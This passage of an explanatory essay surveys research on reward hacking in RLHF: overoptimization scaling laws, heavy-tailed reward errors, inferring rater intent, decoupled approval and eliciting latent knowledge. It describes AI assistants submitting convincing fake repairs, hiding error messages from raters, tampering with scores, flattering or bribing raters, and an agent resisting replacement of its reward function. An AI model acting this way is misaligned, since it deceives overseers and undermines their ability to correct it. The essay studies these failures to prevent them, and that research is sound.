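If 100 raters judge a working repair and each has an independent 30% chance of making a mistake, about 70 will approve it. The chance that half or fewer do is about 1 in 45,000. If the same raters judge a broken repair with a trick that 70% of raters miss, about 70 will approve that one too. Asking 10,000 raters would bring the approval rate closer to 70%, but it wouldn't reveal that the repair is broken.

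Rolnick and colleagues' experiments don't cover this second case. Their wrong labels could depend on which digit an image showed, but on nothing else in it. The researchers also assumed that a random process, not an adversary, produced the errors. With the trick, the wrong verdict is the most common one, and that is when their networks began to fail.

Systematic errors do little harm when a system only classifies. In the example of the thousand repairs, a reward model that learned to approve whatever looks right would still be correct 95% of the time. The errors do more harm when a system searches for high scores. Suppose 5% of the assistant's attempts are convincing fakes, and these score slightly higher than real repairs. If the assistant writes n attempts and submits the one with the highest score, the chance of submitting a fake is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and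 99.4% for a hundred, even though the reward model's accuracy stays the same.

If the fakes scored slightly lower than real repairs, the same search would remove them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues more generally that an error is harmless if it adds the same amount to every score, and that harm depends on how errors relate to the behavior that optimization favors. It cites an experiment in which a changed prompt raised a score for a model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

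### Approximation or generalization?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth argues that this is a problem of generalization, not approximation. One line of algebra supports his earlier point that a modest error everywhere would be fine. Let U be the score and V the true value, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If a is the output with the highest score and b the one with the highest value, then

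V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

If every rating is within ε of the true value, a system that optimizes the ratings ends up at most 2ε worse than the best available option, however hard it optimizes. But ε cannot be small if the ratings are wildly wrong in some situations.

Tyre offered a counterexample. At 20, he decided to maximize the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted toward lighter books that he could read faster. He got very little of what he wanted from reading. He blamed a measure that was imperfect from the start, rather than a failure to generalize to a strange new case, because light books are ordinary.

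I think the proof mostly reconciles them.

Page count is a very poor measure of the value of light books, so it was never accurate everywhere. It may have tracked value well enough while Tyre chose books for other reasons, but it stopped doing so once he chose them for their page counts. Wentworth's condition is therefore correct but hard to meet, because "everywhere" includes ordinary options that nobody has yet had a reason to pick.

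Small errors can also add up when a task takes many steps. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes an agent that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human comparisons of short clips. The player must climb a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed to the top and stayed there. Van Roy attributes this to people preferring clips that show progress toward a goal, so that the reward model assigns reward to the progress itself.

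*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can lead to very bad behavior. To use made-up numbers, suppose a goal is worth 100, the step before it is worth −1, and the agent then waits about 1,000 moves for another chance. Pursuing the goal averages about 0.1 per move. Now suppose the reward model wrongly rates the intermediate step at 5. That error of 6 is small compared with 100, but it recurs on every move the agent spends at that step. The agent therefore gets its highest score by staying there forever, while its true reward is −1 per move.

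### The rise and fall of true reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues first measured this effect in language models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using a task of summarizing Reddit posts. They optimized models against a reward model to different degrees, then asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries it scored higher were the ones people liked less. Davis points out that the most heavily optimized summaries were full of tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Human raters hadn't rewarded such text, so the error came from the reward model.

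Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found formulas for this rise and fall. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled pairs of answers, smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and the researchers tracked the gold score while optimizing against a proxy. They measured the distance from the starting model as d = √KL, where KL is the same quantity that the RLHF penalty uses. With a and b as constants fitted to the data, the gold score was

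- R = d(a − b·d) when the system picks the best of n answers;
- R = d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly it fades. For best-of-n, KL equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 148 answers. The score there is 1 standard deviation above the start. At d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers, the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

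Larger proxy models held up better under optimization. The size of the model being optimized mattered less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, which is some evidence that more capable systems don't necessarily reach the decline sooner. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they didn't think either model was capable of deliberately manipulating its grader.

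They also note that their curves don't account for the difference between people's labels and what people actually want. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiment measures the harm from an imperfect copy of the rater, not from the rater's own mistakes. Wen and colleagues' study of misleading answers comes closer to measuring the harm from raters' mistakes. In that study, ordinary RLHF raised human approval while correctness stayed flat, which is a real failure but less severe than a collapse in correctness.

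### More data and newer models

The same pattern appears in newer methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but that each round helps less than the one before.

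Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimization extra data can support. A 70-billion-parameter reward model played the role of the human raters, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In their theory, the largest attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL distance. A distance of K lets a system pick roughly the best of e^K answers, but it can't usefully pick among more answers than the comparisons tell it about. Whichever limit is lower determines the gain. Data therefore bring slowly diminishing returns: by this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 41%.

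The measured peaks fitted the predicted dependence on M well, although for the smallest model a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The trend also held when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels, which agrees with Rolnick and colleagues' results. But the experiment didn't test errors that all favor the same kind of bad answer.

In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy harder eventually stops raising the gold score but doesn't lower it on average. The declines in real experiments therefore suggest that reward models are overconfident about unusual answers, and that better uncertainty estimates could prevent some of the damage.

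### When the error has a heavy tail

The effect of optimizing ever harder depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X now stands for the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Extreme values are much rarer in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution.

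Kwa and colleagues first assume that value V and error X are independent. They prove that as we raise the score an output needs to be selected, the average value of the selected outputs grows without limit if the error is sufficiently light-tailed and value has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed enough compared with value, that average falls back to what it was before any selection.

In the table's example, value and the light-tailed error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The heavy-tailed error is always at least 1, and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³.

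| Minimum score | Average value, light-tailed error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

In the light-tailed case, a high score usually comes from high value and high error together, so about half of the score reflects real value. In the heavy-tailed case, a single enormous error is by far the most likely explanation for a score of 100. Moderate selection still helps, but the benefit fades as selection gets stronger, much as in the experiments.

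### Can a penalty on distance prevent this?

Davis finds it reassuring that RLHF penalizes a model for moving away from the starting model, because a model that threatened or bribed its raters would be very far from one trained on ordinary text.

The mathematics supports this up to a point. Under the penalty, the best policy multiplies the relative probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model offers a bribe once in a billion answers, and a bribe scores 1 point more than an ordinary answer. The best policy then offers bribes about twice in 100,000 answers if β is 0.1, but about a third of the time if β is 0.05. The penalty can therefore work very well, but a modest reduction in its weight can make it ineffective.

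With heavy-tailed errors, even a very small distance can be unsafe. Using the error distribution from the table, the starting model produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that does so 1% of the time raises its average score by more than 10, at a KL cost of about

0.01 · ln(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.16

A policy could raise its average score by more than 10 if one in 100,000 of its outputs were overrated by more than a million points. Its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero while the average score grows without limit and the true value hardly changes. This can't happen if scores are light-tailed or have an upper limit, as with a simple approval or rejection. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them.

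Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using their best example 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 with a KL divergence of more than 13, a very small gain for so much divergence. A better search might find worse cases, and the models were small by today's standards.

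In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty didn't raise the gold score reached at a given distance. It had the same kind of effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

### When value and error are related

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorems seem to predict that true value will keep rising, but in experiments it falls. Kwa and colleagues think the theory and experiments differ because value and error aren't independent.

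A commenter on Wentworth and Tyre's dialogue had objected to this assumption, arguing that the error is the score minus the true value, so there is no reason to expect it to be unrelated to the value. The commenter added that writing U = V + X suggests the score always contains some true value, when the score and the true value might have almost nothing to do with each other in unfamiliar situations. One of the theorems' authors agreed that independence was probably the biggest weakness, but defended the sum as natural when the score leaves out something people value or includes a way to trick the overseer.

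Kwa and colleagues give an example of how much this matters. Value again has a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with a value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. But a score of 10 almost always comes from a mediocre output with a lucky error, because a true value of 10 is vastly less likely. However high we set the threshold, the average value never rises much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, since the best of the mediocre outputs need the least luck.)

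Systematic errors can do worse than this. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze value and error that are both normally distributed but correlated. For a high score m, the expected value is approximately

m · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(V + X)

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that value keeps rising with the score if value varies more than the error does. But suppose the variance is 1 for value and 4 for error, with a covariance of −1.5, so that worse repairs tend to get more flattering errors. The covariance of value with the score is then −0.5 and the variance of the score is 2, so even without a heavy tail, each extra point of score lowers the expected value by a quarter of a point. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which optimization drives value to its minimum.

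### From worse repairs to catastrophe

A falling curve doesn't necessarily mean catastrophe, because the harm also depends on what the system can do. If an assistant can only submit code, the worst result of pursuing approval is convincing code that doesn't work, though that could still be very serious in a hospital or a power station. The suits and databases in Wentworth's examples require a system that can act on its raters or their computers.

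Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study when such wider powers would lead to disaster. In their example of a coding agent for an energy grid, an agent that acts at random would struggle even to get a change accepted. An extremely capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want might rearrange the world in ways that leave little of what they value. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it optimizes almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes. Limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids this and produces valuable results.

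Without such limits, avoiding catastrophe would require the objective to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit of information, so 300,000 comparisons supply less than 38 kilobytes. But pretraining text contains far more information about human values, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a real reward model could extract enough of it. The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best plan for its objective and that nobody corrects the objective along the way.

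When optimization is limited, imperfect ratings usually still do more good than harm if developers stop in time. Distance from the starting model is only a rough guide to when to stop, because reinforcement learning moves much further from that model than best-of-n does for the same improvement. When optimization is unlimited, a small average error does not prevent harm. The outcome depends on the most extreme errors, whether they occur on bad outputs, and what the system can do.

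Stopping in time also requires a way to detect when true value starts to fall. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold score to check against. If every rater misses the same warning, developers who watch only the ratings will see them improve steadily long after the repairs have started getting worse.

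## Can a model of the raters be used to recover what they meant?

If a system has learned which mistakes its raters make, it could correct for them instead of exploiting them. It would then treat an approval as evidence that a repair works, and weigh that evidence using what it has learned about the rater.

In the first repair example, half of all repairs work, but 80% of the repairs that look right work. If the reviewer approves whatever looks right, her approval raises the chance that a repair works from 50% to 80%. But if the assistant polishes every explanation until the repair looks right, she approves everything, and the chance stays at 50%.

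Her approval is then no evidence that the repair works. An assistant that reasoned this way and aimed to make working repairs could do better only by writing better code. Polishing the repairs would gain it nothing, because it would use its model of the reviewer to discount the extra approvals.

This calculation assumes that we already know what the reviewer wants and what mistakes she makes. The hard part is getting a system to learn both from her feedback.

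### Feedback as evidence about a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behavior, usually assumes the person acts alone while a machine watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a cooperative game between a person and a robot. The person knows what she wants, represented by a parameter θ. The robot doesn't know θ but receives the same reward as she does, so it has a reason to learn what she wants and she has a reason to teach it.

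In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started with no idea of θ would conclude that θ is between 0.5 and 1, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but the robot can infer that she values both about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

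The robot can draw this conclusion only if it knows that she is teaching. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that the user might solve the game efficiently by sending θ to the robot, after which both could use ordinary reinforcement learning. The game therefore leaves out much of the difficulty, which is finding good ways for people to communicate what they want.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same idea to a reward function that a designer has written down. They treat the written function w̃ as evidence about the intended one, w, and assume that designers tend to write functions that produce good behavior in the situations they have in mind. In symbols,

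P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · V_w(w̃)) / Z(w)

Here V_w(w̃) measures, according to w, how good the behavior produced by w̃ would be in the situations the designer considered. The constant β is larger for more reliable designers, and Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all the functions the designer could have written. For ratings, the equivalent formula is P(target | ratings) ∝ P(target) · P(ratings | target, rater), where the last factor is the model of the rater.

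They tested the method on a robot that crosses a grid of grass and dirt. The designer rewards reaching a target and staying off the grass, but doesn't think of lava, which appears only after training. Reward functions that punish lava and ones that ignore it lead to the same behavior on a map without lava, so w̃ doesn't favor either. The robot considers a sample of possible functions and picks the route that does best in the worst case, which takes it around the lava, whereas a robot that followed w̃ literally might drive straight through.

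The coding assistant could reason in the same way about tests that cover only 29 February 2028. The designers who wrote those tests might want the program to work in every leap year, or they might care only about 2028. A cautious assistant would allow for both possibilities by fixing the date check for every leap year.

The robot's caution has a drawback, because it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also did worse when a classifier labeled the terrain before the robot reasoned about it. More important for ratings, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model of the designer's errors and left systematic biases to future work. The prior must also give some probability to a goal close to the intended one, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

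### Many goals fit the same behavior

A natural next step is to learn the reviewer's goal and her errors together. Suppose we know exactly which repairs she would approve, and she approves whatever looks right. Each of these accounts predicts all of her verdicts:

- She wants repairs that work, but mistakes a good appearance for a working repair.
- She wants repairs that look right, and never makes a mistake.
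- She wants repairs that look wrong, and always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular, and approves good-looking repairs out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person's behavior π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can be part of a pair that fits, because the planner could ignore R and always produce π.

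Results like this often stop mattering once we prefer simpler explanations, but here the preference doesn't help. Let K be the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. From any pair that fits, we can compute the behavior by applying p to R. From the behavior, we can build the pair in which the person wants exactly what she does. Both steps take only short instructions, so

K(she wants exactly what she does) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c

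where c is the length of those instructions. Reversing the sign of the goal and telling the planner to aim for the opposite also takes only a short instruction. The true explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation we would accept is much longer than the simplest ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one anchoring experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

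More ratings can't solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of how the person would act in every situation. The possible harm is also large, because whatever an agent does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior would make the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

People nevertheless work out each other's goals every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observed behavior alone. For instance, we might assume that a verdict someone reaches after more checking is closer to what she means. Suppose our reviewer approves the 29 February repair, tries the year 2032, sees a crash and withdraws her approval. Under this assumption, we would conclude that her first verdict was a mistake. But her behavior could also be explained by her wanting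 a repair that looked right, and being satisfied until this one stopped looking right.

A language model could learn many such assumptions from text, where people often describe someone as fooled, careless or in a hurry. I think this makes the theorem less discouraging in practice. But the model would still have to treat those descriptions as correct, and people's judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and sometimes within the same person.

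### When the model of the rater is partly wrong

Even if we accept some assumptions and model the reviewer, the model will leave things out. The most common models assume that people choose optimally or make mostly random errors, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that the real relationship between preferences and behavior is much more complex.

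A model can predict behavior well and still be wrong about the values behind it, as Steinhardt (2018) explains in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. In one of his examples, a model infers shoppers' tastes from the drinks they buy but has no information about the weather. If people buy more cold drinks on hot days, the model may attribute the difference to another variable that is correlated with the temperature.

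The same could happen with ratings. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of warnings in the morning and 50% in the afternoon, and most payment code arrives in the afternoon. A model that leaves out the time of day might infer that reviewers don't care much about warnings in payment code. It could predict their approvals quite well, and more data from the same schedule would only make it more confident in that inference.

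Steinhardt suggests requiring a model to predict well in many different circumstances, including after interventions. For example, if we moved payment code to the morning, the model would predict too many approvals of code with warnings. Such tests would expose many errors about reviewers, but they wouldn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the four accounts of the reviewer make the same predictions in every circumstance.

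A system that learns how people go wrong might also exploit their weaknesses. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulated systems that chose one of 1,000 videos for a user each day, with the goal of getting the user to watch to the end. Whether the user did so depended equally on their preferences and on weaknesses such as susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system with information about both got users to finish the video about 77% of the time, but its users averaged about −2.4 on a scale where 0 is the value of their other activities. A system that chose the video each user would like best got them to finish it 46% of the time, and its users averaged about +3.

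At first, a system with information only about users' weaknesses did them more harm than one with information only about their preferences. The simulation gave these systems the wrong goal from the start, so this result isn't evidence against giving information about weaknesses to a system whose goal already matches its users' goals. But a system that learns its goal from flawed feedback may learn people's weaknesses before it learns the right goal.

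### Raters who see only part of what happens

Some errors are easier to model because they come from missing information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a rater who sees only part of what an AI does, forms beliefs about the rest, and rates the behavior based on those beliefs. In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads.

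In this example with made-up numbers, an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 1, a failure with a visible error message −0.5, a failure with a hidden one −2, and not trying 0. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try, so she values that log at 0.1 · (−2) = −0.2.

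| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs openly | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.2 |

Ordinary RLHF would train the assistant to hide errors, the worst of the three options. If the rater instead thought that more than 25% of empty logs came from hidden failures, open installation would look best to her.

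Lang and colleagues define two ways this kind of training can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the assistant makes raters overestimate its work more than they would under the best policy, so it looks better to them. In overjustification, it makes them underestimate its work less than they would under that policy, but does less valuable work as a result. For example, it might fill the log with reassuring details that the rater would rather not read, because she would otherwise doubt that it had done anything.

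They prove that at least one of these must happen whenever RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, provided that each course of events always looks the same to the rater. The proof is short. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value to the rater. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that RLHF prefers has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the left side is larger. The right side must be larger too, so E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower.

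Suppose the training process knows exactly what the rater sees and believes. It can then attribute each rating to what she thought had happened. Some uncertainty may remain, however. When she sees a successful installation, she might think it equally likely that the assistant was hiding errors or that it wasn't. If she values what she sees at 1, her rating reveals only that

0.5 · v(success while hiding errors) + 0.5 · v(success without hiding them) = 1

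Both values could be 1, or the first could be 5 and the second −3. A system that settled on 5 and −3 would learn to hide errors even with a perfect model of the rater. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the rater never sees the two cases separately.

In four toy cases with a simulated rater, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with training that modeled the rater's view. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the other method found it in three cases. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the ratings in that case didn't determine the right answer. They also prove that if the ratings do determine the values, small errors in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But a model that leaves out a whole kind of mistake may not be close enough for this result to apply.

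### Working out what the rater believed

Nobody judging a large program has beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people judge work by a limited number of features, such as whether code is valid, simple or secure. The true value of a piece of work is the sum of its features, weighted by how much the person cares about each one. The person's score is the same weighted sum, but over the features they believe the work has.

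One of their examples is a reviewer who misses a security flaw. Suppose she gives 1 point to a valid piece of code with a flaw that she doesn't notice, and −4 to another valid piece with a flaw that she does notice. If we know what she believed in each case, the scores tell us what she wants:

- value of validity = 1
- value of validity + value of a flaw = −4
- so the value of a flaw = −5

We can now correct her first score from 1 to −4, because she noticed the same kind of flaw elsewhere and we knew which flaw she had missed. If she had never noticed one, her scores would fit any value for flaws, including a positive one.

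Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The true values can be recovered if the features of every possible piece of work are weighted combinations of the features that the rater believes she sees across her examples. The rater doesn't have to be right every time, but her examples have to be varied enough that every important kind of problem shows up in her beliefs.

We also don't need to know her exact list of features. A richer model works if it can express everything hers can and her scores still determine the values in it. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model for this. We would train a linear function to predict her scores from the AI's internal representation of what she believes, then apply the same function to the AI's representation of what really happened.

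The proposal assumes that the AI understands the work correctly, and that we can get it to represent the reviewer's beliefs in a compatible form. Lang and Forré suggest asking it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it to stand in for her. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they haven't tested it.

Lang and Forré's theorem does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's, because it assumes that the score reflects the rater's real values applied to her beliefs. This rules out a reviewer who wants the opposite of what she approves. Someone also has to choose sensible features. Lang and Forré note that a trivial model with the single feature "goodness" always fits, but knowing that model would require already knowing what the person wants.

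### Changing what a score can teach

A system whose goal didn't depend on its score would have no reason to manipulate the score. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, called such goals environmental goals in his 2018 essay *Stable Pointers to Value II*. An environmental goal refers to something in the system's world model. For example, the coding assistant would compare plans by whether its world model predicts a working repair. Editing the score file wouldn't help, because the model would predict that the program still crashes.

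This approach assumes that the world model represents whether a repair works, and that developers can find that representation. The Othello experiments showed how easily researchers can miss a representation when they look for it in the wrong terms. If developers use ratings to find it, they may instead find a representation of whether the repair looks right to the reviewer, which fits the ratings better. The representation could also change as the system learns more, so that the goal no longer refers to what the developers had in mind.

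The design by Everitt and colleagues in which an agent judges possible futures by its current reward function has a different weakness. Suppose developers plan to replace a reward function that gives high reward to convincing fakes. If the agent predicts that the replacement will change its behavior, it will judge that future to be worse and have a reason to prevent the replacement. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that plans as if it would always follow its current reward function. That agent has no reason to resist the change, but also no reason to protect the developers' ability to make changes.

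Both versions need an agent that uses a reward function to plan. Ordinary RLHF uses the reward model only to score answers during training. Applying the design to a language model would therefore require changing how the model makes decisions as well as how developers train it.

In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed decoupled approval, in which the system takes one action and asks for human feedback on another, which it chose independently. Training uses that feedback to make the second action more or less likely, so if the first action tampers with the feedback, it no longer gets credit for the result.

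Suppose the assistant tampers with its scores a fraction p of the time, which makes every recorded score 1. Without tampering, an honest repair gets 0.95 on average and a proposal to tamper gets 0. Ordinary training favors tampering, because 1 is more than 0.95. With decoupled approval, the average recorded scores are

- for a proposal to tamper: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p
- for an honest repair: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.95 = p + 0.95 · (1 − p)

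The honest repair scores higher unless the assistant already tampers every time. The gap between the two scores is 0.95 · (1 − p), so more tampering narrows it but never reverses it.

The result changes if tampering can favor particular proposals. If tampering gave a score of 1 to every proposal to tamper and 0 to every honest repair, it would score higher than honest repair once p exceeded about 0.49. An assistant that rarely tampered would still learn to stop, but one that had already learned to tamper frequently might not.

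Decoupled approval also requires people to judge a proposal without seeing its results, which is difficult for complicated work. It doesn't correct their honest mistakes either, because they will approve a convincing fake whether or not the assistant carries it out. The method protects how a rater's judgment is recorded as a score, but it doesn't make the judgment more accurate.

### Reward models that ignore misleading features

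Several recent methods try to improve the reward model by stopping irrelevant features, such as length or flattery, from affecting its scores. Their developers call these methods causal because the aim is to keep the score the same when someone changes only the irrelevant feature.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, built a dataset in which "Yes, you are right." began the better answer in 80% of pairs and the worse answer in the other 20%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model using only this phrase to score answers would add ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39 points, to answers that began with it, so an assistant could raise its score by agreeing with everyone.

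To prevent this, Wang and colleagues add a penalty during training whenever the reward model's scores have different distributions for answers with and without the phrase. They handle length the same way, by grouping answers by length and comparing the groups. They report that the method reduces bias related to length, flattery, irrelevant concepts and demographic groups.

The penalty can also remove useful information. Suppose a reward model gave 1 to every working repair and 0 to every broken one. If 80% of the repairs with a clear explanation work and only 20% of the others do, the model would give clearly explained repairs an average score of 0.8 and the others 0.2. The penalty would push the model away from these correct scores, even though changing a repair's explanation never changes the repair's score.

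Wang and colleagues describe equal distributions as only a necessary condition for ignoring a feature, but in this example they aren't necessary, because explanation and quality are related. They also test a version that compares preferred answers only with each other, and rejected answers only with each other. That version would leave the perfect reward model unchanged if the preferences were correct, but reviewers who are fooled by explanations would put some broken repairs in the wrong group.

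Other methods change the training data. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes one called RRM, which adds examples that go against a misleading pattern, and another called CROME, which varies the features that should matter to strengthen their influence. Of 1,000 pairs in a dataset like the one with the flattering phrase, 800 would have the phrase in the better answer and 200 would have it in the worse one. Adding 600 pairs with the phrase in the worse answer would make the numbers equal and reduce the expected bonus to zero.

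Developers can add the right examples only if they know which pattern is misleading. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that is meant to work without developers naming each misleading pattern in advance. The method splits the reward model's representation of an answer into two parts, and only the first part affects the score. Training limits how much information the first part can hold and removes from the second part anything that would help predict people's preferences.

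Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models and better results after RLHF on both mathematics and dialogue. They also report less sensitivity to length and flattery. But the training objective doesn't distinguish good reasons for a preference from bad ones. If length helps predict which answer people prefer, the objective favors moving length from the second part to the first. Only the limit on information counters this, and it should mostly remove features that add little to the predictions, so a strong and consistent bias could survive.

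When reviewers approve whatever looks right, appearance is a real cause of their approval, not a misleading correlation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in a footnote, where they define "true" causes as what the user believes to be true. A reward model that perfectly learned the causes of these reviewers' preferences would still reward repairs that look right but don't work. To prevent that, developers would have to make the model ignore appearance, and they would need some examples where they knew whether the repair worked regardless of how it looked.

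## Can a system be trained to report what it knows and not what raters would believe?

Reviewers who approve whatever looks right can't identify repairs that look right but don't work. The system that wrote the repairs may contain information about which ones fail. If an assistant skips the date check only for the date in the demonstration, and correctly predicts that the demonstration will run without crashing, its calculations probably represent the trick somewhere. Developers could try to get the truth about the repair from the system instead of inferring what raters meant from their ratings.

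The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a story about a guarded diamond.

### The vault and its two reporters

The diamond sits in a vault run by an AI, because its owner doesn't know how to operate the vault's sensors and machinery. The AI contains a predictor, a network that predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, and a second network learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted video the second network scores highest.

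The search might find a plan that stops the thief, or one in which the thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The two videos look the same to the owner, but the predictor must have processed the two plans differently. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond only because of the picture, its calculations must include the picture.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People answer these questions in simple cases where they are confident of the truth, and training adjusts the reporter to match their answers. Christiano and colleagues hope the reporter will also answer truthfully in cases that people can't follow.

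Two very different reporters would match the answers equally well. A direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond's location in the predictor's model and puts it into words. A human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer. (It is a close relative of the system in Christiano's 2015 essay that predicts the labeler.)

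For the coding assistant, the question would be whether a repair works:

| Repair | Rater's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles every leap year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Still crashes in the demonstration | No | No | No |
| Uses a trick that the rater can't detect | Yes | No | Yes |

A careful developer trains the reporter only on repairs like the first two, because the rater gets the third one wrong. Both reporters then have zero error no matter how many examples there are, as with the perfect rater. If the training data accidentally includes a few repairs of the third kind, labeled with the rater's mistaken answer, the human simulator fits the data better.

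Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work however the predictor thinks. One person proposes a method, and another tries to describe a plausible predictor for which it could produce the human simulator. If the second person succeeds, the method has failed. This standard is very demanding, and a method that fails it might still work on every network anyone actually builds.

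### Evaluators who know more

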